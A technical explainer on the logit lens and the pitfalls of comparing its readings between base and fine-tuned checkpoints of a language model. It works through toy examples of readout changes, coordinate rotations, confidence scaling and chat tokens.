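# Comparing logit lens readings between fine-tuned versions of a language model

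## What the logit lens reads, and what is compared between checkpoints

The logit lens is a method for looking at what a language model has computed partway through its layers. The model predicts the next word using a stack of layers, often several dozen, and normally only the last layer's result goes through the output step that turns it into a prediction. The logit lens applies the same step to the earlier layers, which gives a list of likely next words at each layer. People tend to read each list as the model's prediction so far.

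Researchers also use the lens to compare two versions of one model, for example before and after its developers trained it to act as an assistant. A difference between the two readings sometimes shows what the training changed and at which layer. But the lens is a short calculation, and its results can also differ for many other reasons.

### From text to next-word probabilities

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, their account of a tool that shows non-experts the inside of a model. The model turns each token into a vector, meaning a long list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to that vector. The vector at one token position after one layer is the hidden state; many papers call it the residual stream at that layer.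 Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step from one layer to the next as

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

where h_l is the hidden state at layer l and F_l(h_l) is whatever that layer contributes. Part of the contribution comes from attention, which lets a position draw on the states of earlier tokens but never later ones. The rest comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Because layers add, a layer can remove something from the state only by adding its opposite.

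At the start of the stack, the state encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the end, a single fixed matrix is enough to turn the state into a next-token prediction, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) explains. The model first normalises the state, rescaling it to a standard size, and then multiplies it by this matrix, called the unembedding and written W_U. The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the multiplication gives one score per token, called a logit. The final normalisation and the unembedding together make up the readout. A function called softmax then converts the logits into next-token probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The model does this at every position in the input, but uses only the prediction at the last position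 when it writes new text.

### The formula and what it leaves out

The logit lens takes the hidden state at some earlier layer l and sends it through the same operations:

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

*LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, both give the formula in this form. At the last layer, the formula is the same as the model's output step, so it must reproduce the real output. Checking that it does will catch a bug in the code, but won't show whether the reading at a middle layer means much.

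What happens at a middle layer is easiest to see from the full computation. Applying the addition rule over and over, Belrose and colleagues write the model's final logits as the readout of h_l plus the contributions of all the layers still to come. The logit lens sets those contributions to zero. A reading at layer 20 of a 32-layer model is therefore the answer to a hypothetical question: what would the output be if the remaining layers added nothing? The model never ran that way during training, and there is nothing special about zero. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the readout may depend on getting it. (Belrose and colleagues measured several failures of the lens and proposed a learned correction, the tuned lens.)

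A toy model with two tokens, Paris and Rome, and hidden states of two numbers shows the effect. Its unembedding row is (2, 0) for Paris and (0, 1) for Rome, and its normalisation divides a state by the root mean square of its entries, as in many current models. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the state halfway through the layers is (1, 7). Its root mean square is 5, so the normalised state is (0.2, 1.4). The logits are 0.4 for Paris and 1.4 for Rome, and softmax gives Paris 27% and Rome 73%. The later layers then add (6, −6), so the final state is (7, 1). This normalises to (1.4, 0.2) and gives logits of 2.8 for Paris and 0.2 for Rome, so the model's final output gives Paris a probability of 93%.

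So the lens shows Rome at half depth, even though the model would not answer Rome. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the (6, −6).

### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

The technique got its name in August 2020, when nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried it on GPT-2. That is a very old model now, and many later ones have given messier readings, but the post still shapes how people read the plots. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. (The readings came from just before the final normalisation's learned scaling, a small departure from the formula above.)

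nostalgebraist fed the model part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top guess at each layer and position. Very early layers often gave nonsense. Then came shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, often close to the final answer well before the last layer. After "an aut", a middle layer proposed "oreceptor", and later layers arrived at the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess went from "million" to a comma, and the correct "billion" never won.

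Logit lens readings are not guaranteed to make sense. A model could compute the same function as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would return gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why real models don't do this. Nothing in particular would make a layer change the coordinates if it only adds to the state, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one big one.

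To measure how the guesses converged, the post used the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, KL(p || q) is the sum over all tokens of p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token)). It is zero when the two are identical. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. In the Paris example, the divergence of the halfway distribution from the final one is 1.39 nats, or 2.0 bits. In the opposite order, it is 0.99 nats. Papers differ in which order they use.

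In the plots of KL(final || layer), the input token seemed to vanish after a single layer, and nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input immediately. Two commenters suggested measuring from the input instead. Plots made this way from the same hidden states still showed a jump at the first layer, but a far smaller one, and some input tokens kept fairly high ranks deep into the network.

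Another case in the post is a warning about words that fail to appear. The first sentence of the text was about people who use the word "plasma" for a state of matter. The second began "Other times, when people say", and the next word was "plasma" again. GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but at that position the word ranked poorly in the lens until the very last layers. The model obviously had the word available somewhere, in a form or at a position where this reading did not show it. nostalgebraist was careful about this and called the method a lens because it shows some of what is in the activations and not all of it. (A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier language model, had described essentially the same technique a few months before.)

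The method spread mainly because it needs no training or labelled data, and anyone with the weights already has the matrix. Northeastern University's course page *Week 1* implements it in two lines of code, including the softmax, but skips the normalisation. In the toy model, skipping it would reduce the halfway probability of Paris from 27% to under 1%. Wang packaged the method for the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models and lists uses in work on reasoning, multilingual models and safety. When Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, nine of the ten who finished found something that might be interesting in their own prompts. One of them, looking for gender stereotypes, gave the model a list of pairs like "actor: actress" ending in "pilot:", and saw "steward" rank highly before the last layer, but was not sure how to draw firm conclusions about the model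 from this.

### The checkpoints

Comparing two models seems like one way to reach firmer conclusions, since the second reading provides a baseline for the first. The models are usually checkpoints, which are sets of weights saved at different points in one model's training.

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces the base model, and all later training is post-training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as teaching the model to imitate example dialogues. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers, and the training objective measures that preference relative to a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, often based on an automatic check, as with maths problems.

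Models are often fine-tuned with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used this order in *Olmo 3* and released the model after every stage, along with RL-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. But Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, according to Laubrock. For many models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3 8B, which Laubrock studied, the only checkpoints to compare are the base model and the finished assistant, so a difference between them could come from any stage in between.

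Training may change a model's hidden states, its unembedding and its normalisation's learned scale, so a difference between two checkpoints' readings may come from the readout as well as the hidden states. Researchers often change the prompt too, because an assistant normally gets its input in a chat format and a base model gets plain text. *Semantic Gravity Wells* instead compared readings from a single 28-layer model under two prompts, one of which told the model to avoid a certain word. The word had almost no probability in the first 22 layers under either prompt, and its probabilities under the two prompts diverged after that. Both readings used the same weights, so the readout could not have caused the difference.

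### One token's probability at the same layer

The simplest comparison is to plot one token's lens probability at each layer in both checkpoints. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this with GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model that they trained with DPO to produce less toxic text. They averaged the probability of one swear word at each layer over 295 prompts that the original model continued with that word. After DPO, the layers promoted the word far less. The layers that promoted it most were all MLP layers.

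Two such curves can diverge at a layer that training did not change. In the toy model, suppose a fine-tuned version has the state (5, 5) at half depth where the base model had (1, 7), so that the lens gives Paris 73% instead of 27%. If the readout is the same in both, something at or below half depth must have changed, but it could be any of those layers, or several. The curves may also diverge well above the layer responsible, if the change first takes a form that doesn't affect the probability the readout gives the chosen word.

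*SIRF* (2026), a paper on a model that screens accounts on an online platform, draws such a conclusion from three descendants of an instruction-tuned Qwen model: one with further pretraining on policy documents and related text, one with SFT on labelled accounts, and one with both. It reads each model with that model's own normalisation and unembedding. The correct label emerged near layer 30 in both models that had SFT, but its final probability was higher in the one that also had further pretraining (0.66 against 0.40 for one account and 0.50 against 0.35 for another). *SIRF* concludes that the further pretraining put the policy into the middle-to-late layers and that SFT taught the model to turn it into a label.

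That may well be right, but the curves come from three sample accounts. The paper also cites in support a check in which the lens at the last layer matched the model's actual output 97.6% of the time. Agreement is almost guaranteed at the last layer, and the claim is about earlier layers. The paper acknowledges that confirming the claim would take larger samples and stronger causal methods.

### The depth at which a checkpoint settles

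A researcher can also measure how early each checkpoint gets close to its own final prediction, rather than following one chosen word. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) defines the convergence gap as the KL divergence of each layer's decoded distribution from the same model's final distribution, KL(p_l || p_L). Zhou compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The instruction-tuned models stayed farther from their final predictions until later layers.

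Post-training may have moved the decision into the late layers, or given those layers more to do. The toy model shows that the measure can detect a change in how a model reaches its answer even when the answer stays the same. If the fine-tuned version goes from (5, 5) to the same final state as the base model, (7, 1), their outputs are identical, but the gap at half depth is 0.19 nats for the fine-tuned version and 1.39 for the base.

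The gap at half depth can change even when the halfway state doesn't, because it also depends on the final output. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the halfway state at (1, 7) and changes only the last layers, so that the final probability of Paris rises from 93% to 99%. The gap at half depth then doubles to 2.79 nats.

Other definitions of settling can give different answers. *SIRF* counts a label as having emerged once its probability passes 0.1. By that measure, the further pretraining affected how strongly labels emerged but made almost no difference to the depth at which they emerged.

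### Words that surface in only one checkpoint

The most open-ended comparison has no target word. The researcher compares the top-ranked words in each checkpoint and notes which are new. Gurnee and colleagues did this with the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens. They found that after post-training, words for an assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared while the model was still processing the user's message. A reader may be inclined to conclude that training gave the model a new disposition and that these words describe it.

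One can also subtract hidden states first and decode the difference, in the hope of learning what a model was fine-tuned on without seeing the data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 pretraining texts through a fine-tuned model and its original, took the difference between their hidden states at the middle layer, and averaged it at each of the first five token positions. They decoded the averages with the logit lens and with Patchscope, a method that inserts a vector into a prompt and records what the model predicts next. They tested 33 fine-tuned models. For one trained on risky financial advice, the Patchscope list included "stocks" and "investments", although the texts were unrelated to finance.

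Decoding the difference between two states gives a different result from subtracting their readings. In the toy model, (5, 5) minus (1, 7) is (4, −2), and the lens gives Paris 96% for this difference, higher than for either state alone. It also gives Paris 96% for (0.04, −0.02), because the normalisation scales every vector to the same size. A clear list of words therefore shows the direction in which the states moved, but not how far.

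An empty list is also hard to interpret, because a model can learn what it was fine-tuned to learn and still leave little for the lens to find. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces they found are a form of overfitting to narrow data, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning set removed most of them. In some cases the mixing also weakened what the model was supposed to learn, but in others the model still learned it.

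## Which errors of the lens cancel between two checkpoints

A logit lens reading at a middle layer can badly misrepresent what the model is about to predict. Subtracting the base model's reading from its fine-tuned descendant's removes this error only if the error is the same in both, just as a miscalibrated scale shows the right weight loss only if it is off by the same amount both times. Fine-tuning changes several of the things that the error depends on, so some of it may remain after subtraction.

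### The failures measured in 2023

Belrose and colleagues documented the main errors on models that are now old. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. They measured the error by averaging each token's lens probability over every position in a dataset, averaging the model's final probabilities in the same way, and taking the KL divergence between the two averages. In most layers it was about 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the averaged final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits, despite the models' very different sizes. Errors at single positions can average out in this measure, but in GPT-Neo the lens gave some words too much probability and others too little across the whole dataset.

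BLOOM and OPT-125M had a different problem. In more than half their layers, the top token was often the one the model had just read, not a plausible next token.

Belrose and colleagues also examined the hidden states. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates that appear at layer 4 vary so much that they dominate the covariance matrix, the table of how the coordinates vary together. After they removed those two, the covariance still drifted steadily across layers, so that distant layers resembled each other less than neighbouring ones. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, whose format the readout expects.

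Newer models still seem to have the format problem, though the evidence is less direct. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the assumption that a middle state is already in the output format a critical limitation of the lens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes readings as informative in the final third of a network and often gibberish in early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the top guesses at early layers mostly came from outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. The likely reason is that these guesses are close to random, and tens of thousands of tokens are outside the top 1,000.

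Models also differ in the layer at which the lens starts to work. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports the lens's accuracy by layer for two models that take speech as input. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy reached 40% in the middle layers and climbed towards 100% from layer 21. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero until layer 19. The logit lens also still misses answers that the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction, can find. On 401 questions that Qwen3-4B-Base got wrong, the logit lens recovered the right answer 29.2% of the time and the tuned lens 39.2%, according to *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026). None of these studies reports a bias figure to compare with GPT-Neo's 4 to 5 bits, or tests whether current models echo their input.

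### When subtraction removes an error

Take the logit margin between two words, which is one word's logit minus the other's. Suppose that an ideal decoder would find a margin of m_B in the base model's state, and that the lens shows m_B + e_B, where e_B is the error. For the descendant it shows m_D + e_D. The difference between the readings is then

(m_D − m_B) + (e_D − e_B)

The error cancels only if e_D equals e_B, meaning that both checkpoints have the same error, however large. Even a small error distorts the comparison if training doubles it.

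An equal error in both checkpoints does not cancel if the researcher subtracts probabilities instead of margins. Suppose there are only two words, the true margins are 3 in the base model and 2 in the descendant, and the lens understates both by 2. The difference in margins is still 1. But the true probabilities are 95% and 88%, a drop of 7 percentage points, while the lens shows 73% and 50%, a drop of 23 points, which makes the effect of training look about three times as large.

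When the input echo cancels, it can hide real changes. If the top word in both checkpoints is the current input token, comparing top words shows no difference at those layers, even if training changed the states.

Large coordinates distort the lens reading through the normalisation. For example, a state might be (3, 1, 10), with two words whose unembedding rows pick out the first and second numbers. Neither row uses the 10, but it inflates the root mean square, so the margin shrinks from 2 to 0.33 and the first word gets 58%. If fine-tuning halves the large coordinate to 5, the first word gets 64%, even though the part of the state that distinguishes the two words hasn't changed.

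The lens leaves out what the later layers add, and training often changes that too. In the Paris and Rome example, the later layers added (6, −6) in the base model but only (2, −4) in the fine-tuned version that started from (5, 5). A constant correction that fit one checkpoint would therefore be wrong for the other.

Some evidence from real models suggests that errors don't fully cancel. Zhou matched the checkpoints on final confidence and measured the extra convergence gap of instruction-tuned models late in the network, using both the plain readout and a tuned one. The extra gap was 0.425 nats with the plain readout and 0.762 nats, nearly twice as large, with the tuned readout. Tuned lenses have errors too, so 0.762 can't be assumed correct, but the difference means that at least one of the two methods has an error that subtraction didn't remove.

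### Splitting a difference into readout and state

One source of unequal errors is easy to isolate, because a researcher can compute it exactly. Write h_B and h_D for the base model's and the descendant's hidden states at the same layer and token, W_B and W_D for their unembeddings, and N_B and N_D for their final normalisations, each with its learned scale. The descendant's logits minus the base model's are W_D N_D(h_D) − W_B N_B(h_B). Adding and subtracting W_D N_D(h_B) splits this into two parts:

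readout change = W_D N_D(h_B) − W_B N_B(h_B)

state change = W_D N_D(h_D) − W_D N_D(h_B)

The readout change is how much the reading changes when the base model's state goes through the descendant's readout instead of its own. The state change is how much the reading changes when the descendant's state then replaces the base model's and the descendant's readout stays in place. The two add up to the full difference. The same method works for margins, probabilities or any other number computed from a reading.

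The split isn't unique, though. A researcher could equally well change the state first and the readout second. In the Paris example, let the halfway state go from (1, 7) to (5, 5) as before, and suppose that fine-tuning also changed the unembedding row for Paris from (2, 0) to (3, 0). The margins of Paris over Rome are then:

| | Base readout | Descendant readout |
|---|---|---|
| Base state (1, 7) | −1.0 | −0.8 |
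| Descendant state (5, 5) | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The margin differs by 3.0 in total, from −1.0 to 2.0. Changing the readout first attributes 0.2 (7%) to the readout and 2.8 to the state, while changing the state first attributes 1.0 (33%) to the readout and 2.0 to the state. Neither split is the correct one, because part of the effect comes from the two changes together. The longer Paris row has a larger effect when the state contains more of what that row picks out. Averaging the two orders is a reasonable convention, but reporting all four margins is better.

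### Own and common readouts

Researchers usually take one of two shortcuts. They either pass each checkpoint's states through its own normalisation and unembedding (own readouts), or pass both checkpoints' states through the normalisation and unembedding of one of them (a common readout).

When each checkpoint is read with its own readout, its last-layer reading is its real output, but the difference between the checkpoints' readings mixes the state change with the readout change. Using the same readout for both leaves only the state change, but one checkpoint's reading then no longer leads to its real output, even at the last layer. The descendant's readout gives the state change as defined above, and the base model's gives the state change with the split done in the other order.

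The choice of readout sometimes makes little difference. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) fed the output of one checkpoint's early layers into another's late layers for five model pairs. The average result was +1.680 logits with the descendant's readout and +1.704 with the base model's. That is reassuring for those models and that measurement, but some changes to a model affect one kind of reading while leaving the model's behaviour exactly the same.

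Adding the same vector c to every row of the unembedding changes every token's logit by the same amount, c · n, where n is the normalised state. This shifts the raw logits but leaves the probabilities and margins unchanged. For example, adding (1, 1) to both rows in the original Paris model raises the halfway logit for Paris from 0.4 to 2.0 and the one for Rome from 1.4 to 3.0, but the probability of Paris stays at 27%. Because the shift depends on the state, it varies from layer to layer and could look like a pattern. Plain gradient descent on next-token prediction wouldn't cause such a shift, because its updates to the rows of a separate unembedding sum to zero. Common optimisers such as Adam can cause it, because they rescale each weight's update. Raw logits can therefore differ between two checkpoints even when the models behave the same, so margins or probabilities are safer to compare.

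Now suppose that someone rotates the coordinates of the whole model. Every hidden state h becomes Rh, where R is a rotation matrix, and every weight matrix changes to match, so that the layers do the same work in the new coordinates. The unembedding becomes W Rᵀ. With RMSNorm, the root-mean-square normalisation of the Paris model, a rotation doesn't change the divisor r, because it doesn't change a vector's length. The learned scale, or gain, does get in the way, because it multiplies coordinates one at a time. But it can go into the unembedding beforehand, by multiplying each column of W by that coordinate's gain, and the gains inside the layers can go into the weights that follow them. (GPT-2's LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which takes an extra step.) The new model's reading is then

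W Rᵀ (Rh / r) = W h / r

which is the old model's reading. Own readouts are unaffected at every layer.

A common readout can give different readings after a rotation. Swapping the two coordinates of the Paris model shows this (the swap is strictly a reflection, but it also preserves lengths). The halfway state becomes (7, 1), and the unembedding rows become (0, 2) for Paris and (1, 0) for Rome. The swapped model's own readout still gives Paris 27%, but the base model's readout, applied to the swapped state, gives Paris 93%. Someone comparing the two models through the base model's readout would find a large change in the state, even though the models compute the same function and give the same readings through their own readouts.

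### Identical models with opposite readings

Reading each model with its own readout doesn't help if only the middle of the network changes its coordinates. Suppose two models have two tokens, no normalisation, and an identity matrix as the unembedding, so that the two numbers in the state are the two logits. The base model B has the state (1, 0) at its middle layer, and its last layer doubles the state to output (2, 0). The descendant D has the same state with the coordinates swapped, (0, 1), and its last layer swaps them back and doubles them, so it also outputs (2, 0). On every input, if B's middle state is (a, b), D's is (b, a), and both models output (2a, 2b).

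At the middle layer, the lens gives the first token 73% in B and 27% in D. Both models finally give it 88%, and no test of their outputs could tell them apart. Someone comparing the plots would probably report that fine-tuning made the model favour the second token until its last layer corrected it. The convergence gap at the middle layer is 0.08 nats in B and 1.01 nats in D, so D also seems to settle later.

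B and D have the same unembedding, so the own and common readouts agree, and the split correctly assigns the whole difference to the state. But this difference doesn't show that the two models favoured different tokens. Given the next layer, D's middle state favours the first token as much as B's does. A learned map for D could undo the swap, which is one reason to train a separate lens for each checkpoint.

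In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist worries about this problem for a model that rotates its vectors at every layer. A comparison has the problem even if only one of the two models does this.

### Why relatives usually share coordinates

Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce D. A descendant starts as an exact copy of the base model, so to get from B to D, training would have to change the layers that produce the middle state and the last layer, which uses it, together. If only the early layers changed, B's last layer would turn the state (0, 1) into (0, 2), which puts the wrong token on top. If both changed together, the outputs would stay the same, so the change would not lower the training loss. Weight decay would discourage it, because the weights that compute what the last layer adds to the state have squares that sum to 2 in B and 10 in D.

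Measurements of real weights are consistent with this. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared eight base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families with their instruction-tuned versions. Almost every weight matrix had changed at least slightly, but within each layer, the average cosine similarity between old and new weights was about 0.99 or higher, where 1 means the same direction. The average size of the change, relative to the original weights, ranged from 0.6% in Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6% in Llama-3.2-1B.

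Models that behave alike don't always have high similarity. Wang randomly reordered the 8,960 inner neurons of one MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which leaves the layer's function, the hidden state and the lens unchanged, and the MLP's similarity to the instruction-tuned version fell from about 1 to 0.002. The comparison shows that the measure would detect a wholesale reshuffling and that post-training hadn't caused one.

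If a rotation turned every direction of the hidden state by the same angle, the weights that read the state would have a similarity equal to the cosine of that angle. A similarity of 0.99 therefore allows a rotation of about 8 degrees, which is too little to turn one word's direction into another's. But a large change confined to a few coordinates would barely lower the average. In a model with 4,096 coordinates of similar importance, completely rearranging 40 of them would also leave the similarity at about 0.99. If those coordinates distinguish the words under study, the lens could be as misleading as in the example of B and D. I don't know of a reason to expect this, but weight similarity can't exclude it.

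Wang also found much lower similarity, about 0.53 to 0.75, in the Qwen2.5 Coder and Math models, which Qwen's developers made by continuing pretraining from the same base models. Wang gradually replaced one layer of a descendant with the base model's version and measured how much worse the descendant predicted ordinary text. The loss rose by at most 0.0062 nats in four ordinary instruction-tuned models, but by up to 9.09 nats in the 1.5-billion-parameter Coder model. Low similarity doesn't prove that the coordinates have rotated, since the layers may be doing different things, but a shared starting point is a much weaker guarantee of shared coordinates for these models.

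Some studies describe post-training as a rotation. He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. After post-training, the strengths had changed by a nearly uniform factor, and the input and output directions had rotated in almost the same way. This match matters, because the models could no longer produce valid answers when He and Cao restored the base model's directions on only one side. When they then applied the other side's rotation to the restored directions, performance mostly recovered. For the attention layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy on a set of school maths problems returned to 84.0%, compared with 85.1% originally.

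These rotations occur inside each weight matrix and don't show that the hidden state has new coordinates. They are also compatible with Wang's high similarities. When two singular values are almost equal, a tiny change to the matrix can rotate the corresponding directions by a large angle. *GRRR* (2026), another study of weights, also finds the singular values almost unchanged, but reports that part of the update lets a layer read and write hidden-state directions outside its pretrained input subspace. So a direction can gain a new use in the descendant even if the coordinate system as a whole doesn't rotate.

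Zhou tested for a global rotation more directly. Zhou fitted the rotation that best aligned the two checkpoints' hidden states on half of the prompts, then applied it to the other half before exchanging layers. The average result went from +1.609 logits to +1.615. If the descendants' coordinates had differed by a global rotation, undoing it should have changed the result much more. This test could also miss a change in a few directions that matter for one word.

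### How much post-training changes the readout

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun et al., 2025) compares Qwen3-14B-Base with three descendants, two trained with SFT and one with reinforcement learning. In all three, about 97.9% of the unembedding entries and 55.2% of the normalisation weights had changed. These figures count every entry that differs, however slightly, so they don't measure how much a reading changes when each checkpoint is read with its own normalisation weights and unembedding. Many tiny changes may have no visible effect on a reading.

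The counts are also surprisingly similar. The normalisation figure is 55.23% for all three fine-tuned models, although the SFT recipe used a learning rate 50 times that of the reinforcement learning recipe. Perhaps the three models share some difference from the base model that neither kind of training caused. Bai and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning works mainly by changing the output layer, but the unembedding counts of 97.94% for reinforcement learning and 97.88% to 97.89% for SFT are too close to support that.

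Other ways of counting give very different shares of changed weights. *PRISM* (2026) counts a weight only if it changed by more than 1%. By this measure, reinforcement learning changed 5.7% of the weights in the most affected attention matrices of Granite-3.3 and 8.5% in those of Nemotron-H. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts only changes larger than one hundredth of the typical spread of a matrix's weights, and finds none in either of two reinforcement learning runs.

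The size of the change is more useful for judging a lens. In the *What Broke & Why* run that trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model, the unembedding changed by 0.0456% after 200 steps and the normalisation weights by 0.0005%, compared with about 0.11% for the attention and MLP weights. If a change of 0.0456% carried over proportionally, a logit of 20 would move by about 0.01. A change concentrated in a few tokens' rows could move those tokens' logits more. The other run used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. It left the unembedding and normalisation unchanged, so a checkpoint's own readout is identical to the common readout.

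A full post-training pipeline may change a model more than a single reinforcement learning run does, however. The layers in Wang's instruction-tuned models had changed by 0.6% to 15.6%, far more than 0.11%, and their readouts may have changed more too. Wang's results for Llama-3.2-1B also suggest that the end of the network can change as a unit. Moving the instruction-tuned model's last layer towards the base model's raised the loss by up to about 2.76 nats, while moving most of the middle layers had almost no effect.

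In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix alone and listed the tokens that scored highest on each of the 30 strongest directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the lists were the same before and after instruction tuning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top tokens for several directions changed from punctuation and brackets to words in Turkish, Korean and English. Miyashita calls this substantial restructuring, but the lists may exaggerate how much the matrix changed. Apart from the largest, Qwen's singular values are close together, so even a small change to the matrix can rotate the corresponding directions.

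For any pair of checkpoints, a researcher can measure the readout change from the split above by putting the base model's states through both readouts and taking the difference. This takes one extra matrix multiplication per state. Using the descendant's states instead gives the readout change for the other order of the split.

### Changed confidence and new chat tokens

Post-training often changes how confident a model is, which can change the lens readings without changing how the model ranks words. Suppose that fine-tuning multiplies the original Paris model's unembedding by 1.5. The probability of Rome at half depth rises from 73% to 82%, and the probability of Paris at the end rises from 93% to 98%. Fine-tuning leaves the hidden states and the rankings at both depths unchanged. But the convergence gap at half depth nearly doubles, from 1.39 to 2.73 nats, as if the fine-tuned model settled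 on its answer at a later layer. Using the same readout for both models would remove this difference completely, because only the readout changed.

Some models regulate confidence with entropy neurons, which are neurons in the last MLP that hardly favour any particular word. They enlarge the hidden state in directions that the unembedding mostly ignores, so the final normalisation scales down the parts that affect the prediction. These neurons act after a middle-layer lens reading is taken but before the final prediction. If training changed them, the distance between the reading and the prediction would change even if nothing had happened at the middle layer. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether entropy neurons explain the differences in confidence between base and post-trained models. The two kinds of model had largely the same entropy neurons,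 so the explanation is probably elsewhere. It is still unclear where in the network a given model's confidence changed, and therefore whether a common readout would remove the effect.

A more specific problem comes from chat tokens, which mark where each turn of a conversation starts and ends. A base model may hardly have seen them in training. Pretraining tends to push down the logit of a token that never comes next, and post-training then has to raise it. If we add an end-of-turn token to the Paris model, with the row (−1, −1) before fine-tuning and (1, 1) after, its probability at the unchanged halfway state (1, 7) rises from 4% to 47%. Probabilities have to sum to one, so a plot of Paris alone would show a fall from 26% to 14%, even though the logit for Paris hasn't changed. The margin between Paris and Rome is −1 both times, which is a good reason to prefer margins when the vocabulary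 includes newly trained tokens.

Using the same readout for both checkpoints fixes this but can misrepresent the end-of-turn token. The base model's readout has an untrained row for that token, so the token may not appear in the descendant's readings even when the descendant is about to end its turn. If the descendant's readout is used instead, the token can appear in the base model's readings, although the base model would never produce it.

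The tokens also cause problems as inputs. Laubrock cites work that found much of what chat tuning adds to a model's internal representations at the positions of these tokens. Those positions are natural places to look for the effects of post-training, but the base model may never have learned to use the tokens. A difference between the checkpoints there may come as much from this gap in the base model's training as from anything the fine-tuned model has learned.

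## How far hidden states move during fine-tuning

Lens readings from two checkpoints would be fairly easy to compare if fine-tuning barely moved the hidden states. Researchers can measure this movement without decoding anything. It is called drift across training, the change in how the same layer encodes information in two checkpoints. Drift across layers is different and happens from one layer to the next within a model. The size of the drift across training doesn't determine how much a reading changes, because a large drift can leave the reading almost the same and a tiny one can reverse it.

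### Why distance is a poor guide to readings

In one version of the Paris model, each state has four numbers. The unembedding row is (10, 0, 0, 0) for Paris and (0, 10, 0, 0) for Rome, so the last two numbers affect the reading only through the normalisation. At a middle layer, the state is (1, 2, 20, 0), and the lens gives Paris a probability of 27%.

Suppose fine-tuning adds (1, −1, 0, 0) to this state. The shift has a length of 1.4, while the state has a length of 20, and the cosine similarity between the old and new states is 0.998. Yet the lens now gives Paris a probability of 73%. If fine-tuning adds (0, 0, 0, 20) instead, the shift is 14 times as long and the cosine similarity falls to 0.71, but Paris rises only to 33%. Even this small rise occurs only because normalising the longer state shrinks the margin.

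The margin between two words depends on the normalised state along a single direction, the difference between the words' unembedding rows. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a shift in a random direction has on average 1/4,096 of its squared length along this direction. But training is meant to change predictions, so real shifts may favour such directions. Finding out whether they do for a given margin requires computing the state change from the split described earlier.

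The shift of 20 may still matter a great deal to the model, because a later layer could turn it into a different answer.

### What the usual measures leave out

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) use several measures in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. For two of them, they average each text's hidden states over its tokens and compare the averages in the two checkpoints. Cosine similarity compares only their directions. The mean shift is the distance between the centres of the two sets of averages, and it depends on length, so a shift of 5 is large for states of length 10 and negligible for states of length 500. Averaging over tokens hides local changes. In a text of 256 tokens, a shift confined to the one position that a lens reads moves the average by only 1/256 as much.

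Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how the prompts are arranged relative to one another. For one checkpoint, the researcher takes the states for N prompts, subtracts their mean, and computes the dot product of every pair, which gives an N × N table K_B. The other checkpoint gives a table K_D. Then

CKA = ⟨K_B, K_D⟩ / (‖K_B‖ ‖K_D‖)

where ⟨K_B, K_D⟩ multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. A value of 1 means that the arrangement is the same apart from its overall size.

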